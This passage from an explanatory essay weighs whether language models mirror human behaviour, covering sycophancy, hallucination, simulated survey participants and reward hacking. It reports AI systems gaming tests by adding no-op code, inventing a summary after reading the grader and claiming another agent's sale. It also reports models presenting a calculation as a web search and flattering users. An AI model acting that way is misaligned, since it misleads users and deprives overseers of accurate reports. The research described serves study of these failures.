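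If xAI is right, Grok mirrored its users only because its developers had instructed it to. This is closer to Tay's "repeat after me" than to a model picking up a tone without being told to. xAI could have tested the instruction before release by giving Grok a few hateful threads and reading what it wrote.

xAI did not publish its experiments, and there is a rival explanation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the previous weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute told PolitiFact that a single sentence of this kind can fundamentally change how such a system responds. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started one of the antisemitic exchanges itself, with no hateful comment before it. He is quoted in *xAI and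 Grok say sorry for ‘shocking behavior’* (2025) as saying that several users pushed back "and Grok just kept going". If he is right, the instruction about tone cannot explain that post, though the one about political correctness still could.

### How ratings reward agreement

A model may also side with its users because training on human ratings rewarded it for agreeing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants on four kinds of writing task and found all of them sycophantic (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They then examined the human judgments that developers use in post-training, where a rater sees two replies and picks the better one. A reply's agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of the rater's choice. Both the raters and the models trained to imitate them sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct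 one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Developers fit a reward r to the raters' choices, commonly by assuming that

P(rater prefers reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

They then train the model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Ideally, this training multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Here r is the reply's reward, and β measures how strongly the training favours high-reward replies.

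When a user states a false belief, a model might at first agree 30 per cent of the time and correct the user 70 per cent of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60 per cent of comparisons, its reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, so the model agrees 39 per cent of the time. Training with β = 5 multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the model agrees 76 per cent of the time, more often than raters preferred agreement.

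The same formula shows when this won't happen. If raters prefer the correction 60 per cent of the time, training with β = 5 cuts agreement to about 5 per cent. If the model rejects an error so reliably that it agrees only once in a thousand times, training on the biased ratings still leaves agreement below 1 per cent. Amplification needs both biased ratings and a model that already has some tendency to agree before training starts. In computational experiments, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia found that rewards favouring agreement were common and that they shifted behaviour in every configuration they considered. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update that it released in April 2025 and later withdrew fits this pattern.

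The ratings may be less biased than the 2023 study implied. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three collections of human preferences with a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. On this evidence, there is still a pressure towards agreement, but it varies with the subject, the user and how the ratings were collected.

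On this explanation, the person talking to the model supplies the opinion, but other people, the raters, supplied the habit of endorsing it.

### Models and people on the same disputes

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues make the most direct comparison between models and people. They gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions. Another model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do.

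On the requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more often. On the Reddit posts, where voters had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions. The headline result is that models affirm users 49 per cent more often than people do. This figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the charts show each model's difference from the human rate and one of the human rates is zero.

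That zero follows from how the researchers chose the posts. They kept only those on which the forum's voters had ruled against the writer, so no model could have sided with the writer less often than the voters did. The figures for advice and for harmful actions also leave out replies that took no clear side, so the gap applies only to replies that gave a clear verdict. The typical model gave one on 885 of the 3,027 requests, or 29 per cent.

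It also matters which people set the standard. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) noted in a preprint with the same title that the human advice came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit replies. These writers were advising strangers and lost nothing by being blunt. A friend would probably have been kinder. Cheng and colleagues report that the result on the Reddit posts held when they used paid online workers' judgments, but these workers were also strangers. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) also objects that models and people disagree about moral questions in general, so a gap between them may not be deference to the user.

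One test needs no human standard. A researcher describes each quarrel to a model twice, once from each side, and counts how often the model clears the teller both times. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) treats clearing both sides as the mark of moral sycophancy. A model with unusual but consistent morals would still clear one side and blame the other, so a model that clears both must be responding to who is asking.

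Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that challenged them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its replies about 9 per cent higher and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward worse advice.

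These tests used single questions, whereas real users have a chat history. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten disputes adapted from the Reddit forum, where voters had blamed the writer in every case, and counted the replies that did not suggest the writer was at all at fault. They repeated the test with each student's chats placed before the question, and again with a short profile of the student based on those chats.

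| Model | No history (%) | Change with the student's chats (points) | Change with a profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | not significant |

In three of the five models, a summary of the user's chats had far more effect than the full chats. If models simply absorbed the user, the full chats should have had at least as much effect. The summary came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction mattered more than the information. They also tried long machine-written conversations containing nothing about any user. Agreement still rose by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the increase had nothing to do with the person asking.

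Political explanations reflected the user more. Students rated, on a four-point scale, how closely each explanation matched their own views. Giving the model their chats raised the ratings by about a quarter to half a point, but only when the model could infer the students' politics from those chats.

### Whether a model that over-agrees is still a mirror

A model that tells both sides of a quarrel they are right reflects each user's opinion, but it reflects people in general poorly, since they mostly take a side. This excess agreement supports the view that a model reflects its user and counts against the view that it simply reflects the text it was trained on. Someone who holds the persona view could answer that human writing contains many flatterers and that post-training selected one. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that the resemblance is superficial, because human flatterers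 have goals and choose their targets, while a model's agreement is a statistical tendency across all topics and users.

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) question whether the user is central even to sycophantic agreement. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered correctly, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. But they adopted it far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work. When the user and such a source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source.

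In a further test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. They conclude that factual sycophancy happens mostly because models, which usefully revise their answers in light of new information, give the user's word too much weight. However, the test doesn't rule out the ratings as a cause, because training could have built a habit of agreeing into the weights that operates no matter who reads the answer.

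Their other experiments show why the habit is hard to remove. In open models, they found a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and kept most of their other abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The same trade-off appeared between released models. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly or incorrectly, Claude Sonnet 5 switched to the user's suggestion 78 per cent of the time and to a trustworthy source's 98 per cent of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 21 and 27 per cent. Both models received the same kinds of claim, so they differed in how often they followed the user because of how Anthropic had built and trained them.

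## The view that models have failure modes of their own

Differences like the one between Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 fit the rival view. Its supporters accept that models imitate human writing but argue that a model's design, training and scoring can each produce failures that no writer of the training text had.

### The actress and the drunks

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superhuman AI would destroy humanity, make the most general argument of this kind in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a page titled *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, they imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in one bar as an individual, not as a stereotype. She may become very good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect her to become drunk, even if somebody asked her to predict what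 one of the regulars would do and then act it out.

Suppose someone keeps adjusting the actress's brain and retains only the changes that improve her predictions, which is roughly what training does to a network. If a change made her drunk, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the adjuster would undo the change. Similarly, a network would be bad at predicting people's accounts of psychedelic trips if its own processing became disordered. It might expect an English writer to continue in Chinese.

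People often predict each other by empathy. To guess what an angry friend will do, a person can let herself feel a little angry and notice what she wants to do next. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works because the two brains share the same basic structure, whereas a network begins with nothing like a human brain to use as a template. They conclude that a model's humane behaviour is a mask over something that isn't very human-like. They argue that nobody should expect a network to develop a human state of mind because it has learned to predict people, though they don't rule out that some machine could have one.

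Marks and colleagues could accept nearly all of this, because their persona selection model also separates the network from the character it portrays. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs or goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, which is what users interact with. A customer who talks to the actress while she plays Carol will see Carol spill her drink, so he should think about Carol to predict the next few minutes. The actress matters to him only if she departs from the part, for example by having Carol call for higher pay for actors.

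The argument about the actress therefore doesn't show that models will behave unlike people, only that a model's kind words are weak evidence of what the network would do in situations where the role no longer guides it. Since the argument doesn't identify those situations, developers can't use it to work out which failures to look for.

The argument is stronger for drunkenness than it might be for other traits, because drunkenness makes people worse at predicting. Spite or vanity might not, and then there would be no reason for training to remove them. Some evidence also suggests that networks use the same machinery to recognise a trait in others and to display it. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Templeton and colleagues found features in a model that were strongly active on text in which people were sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. When the researchers artificially strengthened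 these features, the Assistant behaved in the same way. Like the work on persona vectors, this shows only what steering can produce, but it makes the actress and her part look less separate.

### False statements from accurate text

Measurable errors are stronger evidence that models have failure modes of their own, because some would appear even if every sentence in the training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove this for a large class of hallucinations (plausible but false statements). They asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

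The proof begins with a quiz about whether statements are valid. Half of the statements come from the training text, which the researchers assume to be entirely true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. The researchers infer the model's answers from the probability it gives each statement. They count a statement as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and as rejected otherwise.

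Every wrong answer on the quiz is linked to falsehoods in what the model writes. If the model accepts a share *s* of the |E| falsehoods, each of those has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up more than *s* of its output. If it also rejects true statements that make up a share *m* of the training text, and its confidence matches the text, then statements it rejects make up about the same share *m* of its output. True statements can account for little of that share, because each rejected statement has a probability of at most 1/|E| and there are far more falsehoods than truths, so nearly all of it must be false.

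The error rate on the quiz is (*s* + *m*)/2, so adding the two amounts gives

share of output that is false ≥ 2 × (quiz error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's confidence departs from the text's. If the last two terms are small, a model that misjudges 10 per cent of the quiz will write falsehoods at least 20 per cent of the time. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pre-training. If the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, multiplying them all by a common factor would reduce its loss, and training tends to find such an easy improvement.

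A model does worst on the quiz when the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. Suppose a small collection of text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private citizens once each. By an estimate Alan Turing devised, the chance that the next mention will concern somebody new is roughly the share of mentions that concern people who appear only once, here 2 in 10. The model has no information about that new person's birthday. But text about birthdays nearly always gives a date, because people rarely write about a birthday they don't know. A model that matches the text will give a date too, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365.

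For a large collection, the theorem gives a definite figure. If N is the number of mentions and *r* is the share of them that occur only once, then with a probability of at least 99 per cent

share of answers that are false ≥ *r* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

If there are 100 million mentions, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person, the right-hand side is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ. A model with perfectly matched confidence would therefore invent at least 18 per cent of the birthdays. This bound is close to the best possible, because the researchers also show that some well-matched model would invent only about 20 per cent. Both figures assume that questions ask about each person as often as the text mentions them, so most of the errors are about obscure people and few are about famous people such as Einstein.

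This failure partly supports each side of the dispute. The model copies the confidence with which well-informed people state a date, but it lacks their information, so it makes a mistake that nobody whose writing it learned from made. Other falsehoods come directly from the training text, because real training collections contain errors and conspiracy theories. A developer who finds a false statement has to check the text to tell which kind it is.

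The theorem applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor predictor of human writing. Assistants that can look things up also hallucinate much less. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1 per cent in each of five fields, including law and finance, when it could browse the web. OpenAI used another model to find the errors.

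### Guessing for marks

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training because of how developers grade models. Most tests, including nine of the ten widely used ones they examined, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting that it doesn't know. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, but add that students later learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school.

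"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests state a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, to discourage guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point from answering and should decline. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only which response earns the most marks. Whether the tests cause hallucination depends on how closely developers train their models to do well on them.

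OpenAI found a case in which pressure to answer does seem to matter. Its researchers removed the charts from a set of questions about them and counted how often a model answered anyway. GPT-5.1 Thinking did so about 34 per cent of the time, whether or not the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single integer. GPT-5.2 Thinking did so 54 per cent of the time when the format was lenient and 89 per cent when it was strict. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to the newer model putting the format instruction ahead of admitting that it could not answer. Both models received the same prompts, so something in how OpenAI made GPT-5.2 must have changed how it resolved that conflict.

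### Words cut into pieces

A model's design can also prevent it from learning a simple fact. Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two before it. Kalai and colleagues consider how such a model would complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both end in "out of", so the model has to give "her mind" the same probability after each. Whatever that probability is, the model will be wrong half the time on average. Human writers don't make this mistake, and training the model on more human text would not fix it.

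Present-day models take in far more of the preceding text, but as tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek's models divide the word DEEPSEEK into D, EEP, SEE and K. The network gets a number for each piece, but the number for EEP doesn't show that it contains two Es, so the network has to work out the spelling from other text. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds the word contains, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

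By 2025, DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, could count letters reliably. It spelled the word one letter at a time, which turned each letter into a piece of text that it could check. The earlier model probably had similar training text, so its failure seems to have come from how it processed the question. In February 2026, Marks and colleagues still listed miscounting the Rs in "strawberry" among the mistakes that models sometimes make. It is uncertain how often the newest models make this mistake when they answer without writing out their reasoning.

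Unnatural inputs can also cause failures. Automated searches have found near-gibberish strings that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse.

### Reward hacking

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen behaviour that the people who set the score did not intend. Developers call this reward hacking, or sometimes specification gaming. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes training GPT-5 to write fast custom routines for graphics chips to replace standard ones. In some cases the model kept the standard routine and added custom code that had no effect, such as adding zeros to the result or multiplying it by ones. The program then appeared to use custom code and still gave the correct answer. The researchers found six kinds of hack in all.

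The formula that explained how ratings amplify flattery also shows when hacking will spread. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model fakes a solution in 1 per cent of its attempts and tries honestly in the rest. Fakes always pass the test, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. With β = 5, training multiplies the probability of each passing attempt by e⁵, or about 148, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. On a task where honest attempts pass half the time, fakes rise from 1 per cent of attempts to about 2 per cent. On a task where honest attempts pass once in a thousand times, fakes rise to about 57 per cent, because training has so few honest successes to reinforce. Hacking is therefore most likely to spread on tasks the model can hardly do.

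In this calculation, a fake that the model never tries can't become more common. Human writing is a likely source of the first attempt, since programmers have described plenty of shortcuts. The text may therefore supply the idea of a hack, while the scoring determines how often the model uses it. Marks and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training can also teach something absent from the text. In 2025, Guo and colleagues found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their training text, while Donoway and colleagues found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to learn to solve them from scratch.

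A hack can be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts a model as trying to exploit the scoring only if its commands show that purpose, for instance by editing the program that collects the results. It doesn't require the model to state this intention, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning.

### Calculator hacking

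Reward hacking also appears in ordinary conversations. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search, which OpenAI named "calculator hacking". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that this was the only new kind of misaligned behaviour the company identified in ChatGPT conversations from four successive releases, and that it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. The paper also reports that OpenAI could have caught it before release by replaying old conversations with the new model.

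Models released after the one that introduced the behaviour still opened a browser to add numbers and then called it research. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 35.2 for GPT-5.4 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. People do claim to have looked things up when they haven't, but they seldom do it this way. Users were also unlikely to notice, since someone who receives the right total has little reason to doubt that a search took place.

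OpenAI classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, which implies that something in training gave the behaviour a high score, but the label alone doesn't establish that scoring was the cause. The company's post does not explain what produced the high score and refers readers to an earlier discussion.

The cause is clearer for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which sometimes wrote programs that handled only the specific examples in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes this at least partly to reinforcement learning that had rewarded such programs.

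### When a failure looks human

People game scores too, so some reward hacks look as if models had copied them from office workers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something that nobody wanted. A customer-service assistant could avoid asking rude customers to rate it. A sales assistant that was short of its quota could log a colleague's sale as its own. An e-mail assistant could hide a message recommending that its user switch to a better assistant. In another setting, the model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grading program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary of the missing article.

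All the leading models tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, both from 2025, least often. Telling a model not to exploit a particular weakness reduced the cheating substantially but did not eliminate it. The cheating that remained is some evidence against the idea that a model simply reflects the wishes of the person instructing it.

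To find out where the tendency came from, the researchers compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first further in reasoning, mostly through reinforcement learning. The second model exploited the scoring more often in every pair, by 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, which fits the large number of programming problems in the training.

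Both models in a pair started from the same human text, so that text cannot explain the increase. But the comparison overstates how much the training taught them to cheat. Some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat, so some of the increase reflects greater ability.

A model's failure can look human without having come from people. Two students who have never met may both guess on a multiple-choice exam because the marking gives them the same reason to. An evaluator who reads only the transcripts can't tell whether a model learned to pad its sales figures from stories about dishonest salespeople or from a score that rewarded a high total. To find out, someone has to compare the model before and after the training in question.

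### An author of limited skill

Marks and colleagues think that most of models' strange mistakes have ordinary explanations. They compare them to a character in a story stating that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, may have believed it too, or may have been unable to write the character any better. A stranger possibility is that the digits are a coded message from the author to readers and have nothing to do with the character. Only that last explanation would count against the persona selection model. If a network can't work out how many Rs are in "strawberry", it can't write a character who does. Marks and colleagues give the same explanation for why some models rate 9.11 as larger than 9.9, or give bizarre answers to slightly altered versions of famous riddles.

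The reply explains miscounted letters well. It also explains many hallucinations, since the network makes up details it lacks, as a novelist makes up a date of birth. It is less convincing when the network demonstrably has the right answer. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, the model confirmed the sum in its private reasoning but answered "No", then apologised and said the equation was true. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network believed both that the Assistant character knows arithmetic and that it says no to simple yes-or-no questions about it. They compare the network to an actor with inconsistent stage directions. This may be right, but it attributes the error to contradictory beliefs rather than ignorance.

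Limited skill doesn't explain reward hacking. A model that adds zeros to its output to disguise a standard routine is responding to what the checker tests for, and in the four pairs of open models, the more capable model cheated more. Someone who holds the persona view would instead need to argue that training had selected a dishonest character.

Ignorance, conflicting directions and a dishonest character can together explain almost any mistake after the fact, so the persona view can be refuted only if its supporters say in advance which one explains a given failure. If the cause is ignorance, the failure should disappear as models improve or when they can work through the problem step by step, as it did when DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word. If the cause is a dishonest character, a model that learns to cheat at programming should also become dishonest about other things, a prediction researchers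 have since tested. A habit that one scoring rule taught directly would be more likely to stay within tasks similar to those where the rule applied.

The equivalent of the coded message would be behaviour that serves a purpose the Assistant doesn't have. The persona-switching mechanism that Marks and colleagues describe could produce such behaviour. For example, if a company trained an assistant to hold its users' attention, the network might switch personas until one kept the user talking, even though none of the personas had the goal of holding attention.

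## How closely models match people who take the same tests

Explanations given after a mistake are hard to refute, but the mirror view also leads to a prediction that researchers can check without looking inside a model. If a model's behaviour comes from people, the model should answer as people do on the same test. Psychologists and social scientists have made many such comparisons, often because they hope to replace some human participants with cheaper simulated ones.

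### Average, spread and change

A model can match people's average answer, the spread of their answers, or the change in their answers when the situation changes. Suppose ten people rate a carbon tax from 0 to 10, and five answer 2 while the other five answer 8. The average is 5, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 3. If a model playing the same ten people answers 5 every time, its average matches theirs, but its spread is zero, and none of the ten people gave that answer.

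Now suppose everyone first reads an argument for the tax. Opponents move from 2 to 4 and supporters stay at 8, so the average rises from 5 to 6. If the model's answers all rise from 5 to 7, they correctly show that the argument works, but they double the effect and don't show that only opponents changed their minds. A pollster may need only the average, but a company that wants to know how its angriest customers will react needs the spread of answers.

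Early studies found that models matched people in some ways but not others. Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of Americans, such as a white, upper-class man who was a strong Republican. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the model's answers about politics closely matched those of real people with the same traits. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in 2024 that when ChatGPT played Americans rating how warmly they felt towards various groups, its average ratings were close to those of a national survey, but its ratings varied less than the survey's.

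### Centaur

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a language model trained to behave like a participant in psychology experiments. The researchers collected 160 experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices, keeping its original weights fixed and adding new ones amounting to 0.15 per cent of the total.

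They held back a tenth of the participants for testing, along with some experiments that were not in the training data at all. The score is the pre-training loss, −ln *p*, averaged only over people's choices, so lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the tasks offered different numbers of options.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised psychological model |
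|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Gambling game with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

In the first row, Centaur's score corresponds to a typical probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44) for the choice the person made, compared with 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models. Psychologists had designed each specialised model for one kind of task, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. In the gambling game, guessing among the three options would score ln 3, or about 1.10. The specialised model did little better than that because the researchers had fitted it to a version with two options.

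Llama's column is more relevant to the mirror view than Centaur's, because Llama had no special training on these sessions. It predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialised models did. However, its input for each prediction included the person's earlier choices in the session, so some of its success may have come from continuing a pattern. Llama's predictions also improved after training on millions of people's choices, which suggests that ordinary text had not already made it an accurate copy of people.

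Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play whole sessions, making every choice itself. In the two-option gambling game, known as the horizon task, its simulated players scored much like people in both average (54.1 points against 52.8) and spread (a standard deviation of 2.89 against 2.90). In another game, some people learned by simple trial and error, some planned ahead and some did both, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same variety.

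### What Centaur's critics found

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose someone chooses between two slot machines 100 times and switches once, when the better machine changes. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right 98 times out of 99, but if the rule makes the choices itself, it will never switch.

Centaur has something of this problem, according to Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. They gave it a game in which one machine paid out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, then swapped the two after 50 rounds. Their test data came from a simple learning program, not from people. Centaur predicted the choices in those data better than Llama did, but adapted only weakly to the swap when it played alone. In some runs it kept choosing the machine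 that now paid out less often. Llama's own play looked more like the test data than Centaur's did.

Namazova and colleagues also repeated the horizon task, for which they did have human data. People explore more when they have more rounds left in which to use what they learn, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues found that its total points can still match people's, because different sequences of choices can earn the same total. On a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, Centaur made substantially more errors than people and predicted their choices less well than a specialised model.

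Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an order to choose J every time. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models in all four. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices, it still did better in two. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns in the sequence of responses and does not truly understand the instructions.

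The false order to choose J every time is a weaker test than it seems. The text still contained the person's earlier choices, which were not all J, so a good predictor should have disregarded the order. The test that left only the choices is harder to dismiss. But Centaur did best with the original text in every task, so it was using more than the pattern of responses.

Other critics object to what Binz and colleagues inferred from their results. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "sans cognition". *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that predicting behaviour successfully does not explain it, and that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways under simple changes to an experiment. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's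 short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. The implausible behaviour is evidence against the mirror view, but the lack of explanation is not, because that view requires only that a model behave like people.

Later work suggests that much of Centaur's accuracy comes from the human choices it was trained on, and less from the size of the underlying model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes much smaller models trained in a similar way. On an unseen experiment about loss aversion, a version with 4 billion weights scored 0.52 and Centaur, with 70 billion, scored 0.51 (lower is better). On one planning task the smaller model did much better, scoring 0.24 against Centaur's 0.46.

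### Predicting the results of social experiments

Most social experiments measure a treatment effect, which is the difference between people who received some message or offer and people who did not. In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 participants. As the economist Steve Bickley explains, they gave the model descriptions of hypothetical respondents and asked how those people would react. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real results, and it could often tell which messages were more effective. But like the model in the carbon tax example, it predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

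Researchers can also ask a model to forecast an experiment's result directly. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, did this for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 per cent accuracy on 276 economic experiments in everyday settings. The method performed worse on experiments about ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

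These forecasts are weaker evidence than simulated participants that models mirror human behaviour. An economist can predict how shoppers will respond to a discount without shopping as they do, and a model may likewise draw on what researchers have written about people. The published result may even have been in the model's training data. Having seen the results can't explain every success, since *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 also predicted the effects in unpublished experiments.

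Better evidence comes from human quirks that appear in simulated participants. People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, even if they were only asked how interesting it was. Griffin and colleagues tested for this illusory truth effect in 1,000 people and 1,000 participants simulated with GPT-3. Each participant rated statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment, and later rated a set that included some of the same statements. In both groups, earlier exposure raised ratings of truth but not of the other qualities.

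In a second study, Griffin and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate an experiment on populist news stories that had involved 7,286 people in 15 countries. GPT-3 reproduced the finding that blaming immigrants made a story less persuasive, which had surprised the original researchers. But it did not reproduce the finding that the effect of populist framing depended on how deprived people felt compared with others.

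This weakness may be common. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. Models seem better at predicting whether a message works than which people it works on.

### People who are too alike and too consistent

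Stanford HAI's *social science moves in silico* lists too little variation in answers as a known fault of simulated participants. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) had already reported this fault in GPT-3.5. Centaur's results suggest that training on real people's choices can restore some of the variation.

Simulated people may also be too consistent. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) draws on an experiment that tested 11 ways of changing attitudes to climate change on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each participant's profile and predicted that person's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action. The correlation between belief and action was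 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Many people say they care about the climate but do little about it, whereas the model seems to have inferred people's actions partly from their attitudes.

The study also tested whether models that predict people's answers well also predict how a treatment changes those answers. On a 100-point scale, the models' predictions of people's answers were off by 24 to 26 points on average, nearly as good as two simple regressions fitted to human data, which were off by 23 to 24. But the models' estimates of treatment effects were off by about 9 points, compared with only 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. How well the models predicted answers in a country was barely related to how well they predicted effects there, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

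Li and Ji used small models, two of them from 2024, so larger ones might do better. Their warning about method would still apply. If researchers can compare a model only with people's ordinary answers, a good match doesn't tell them whether the model will predict people's reactions to something new.

### Sensitivity to wording

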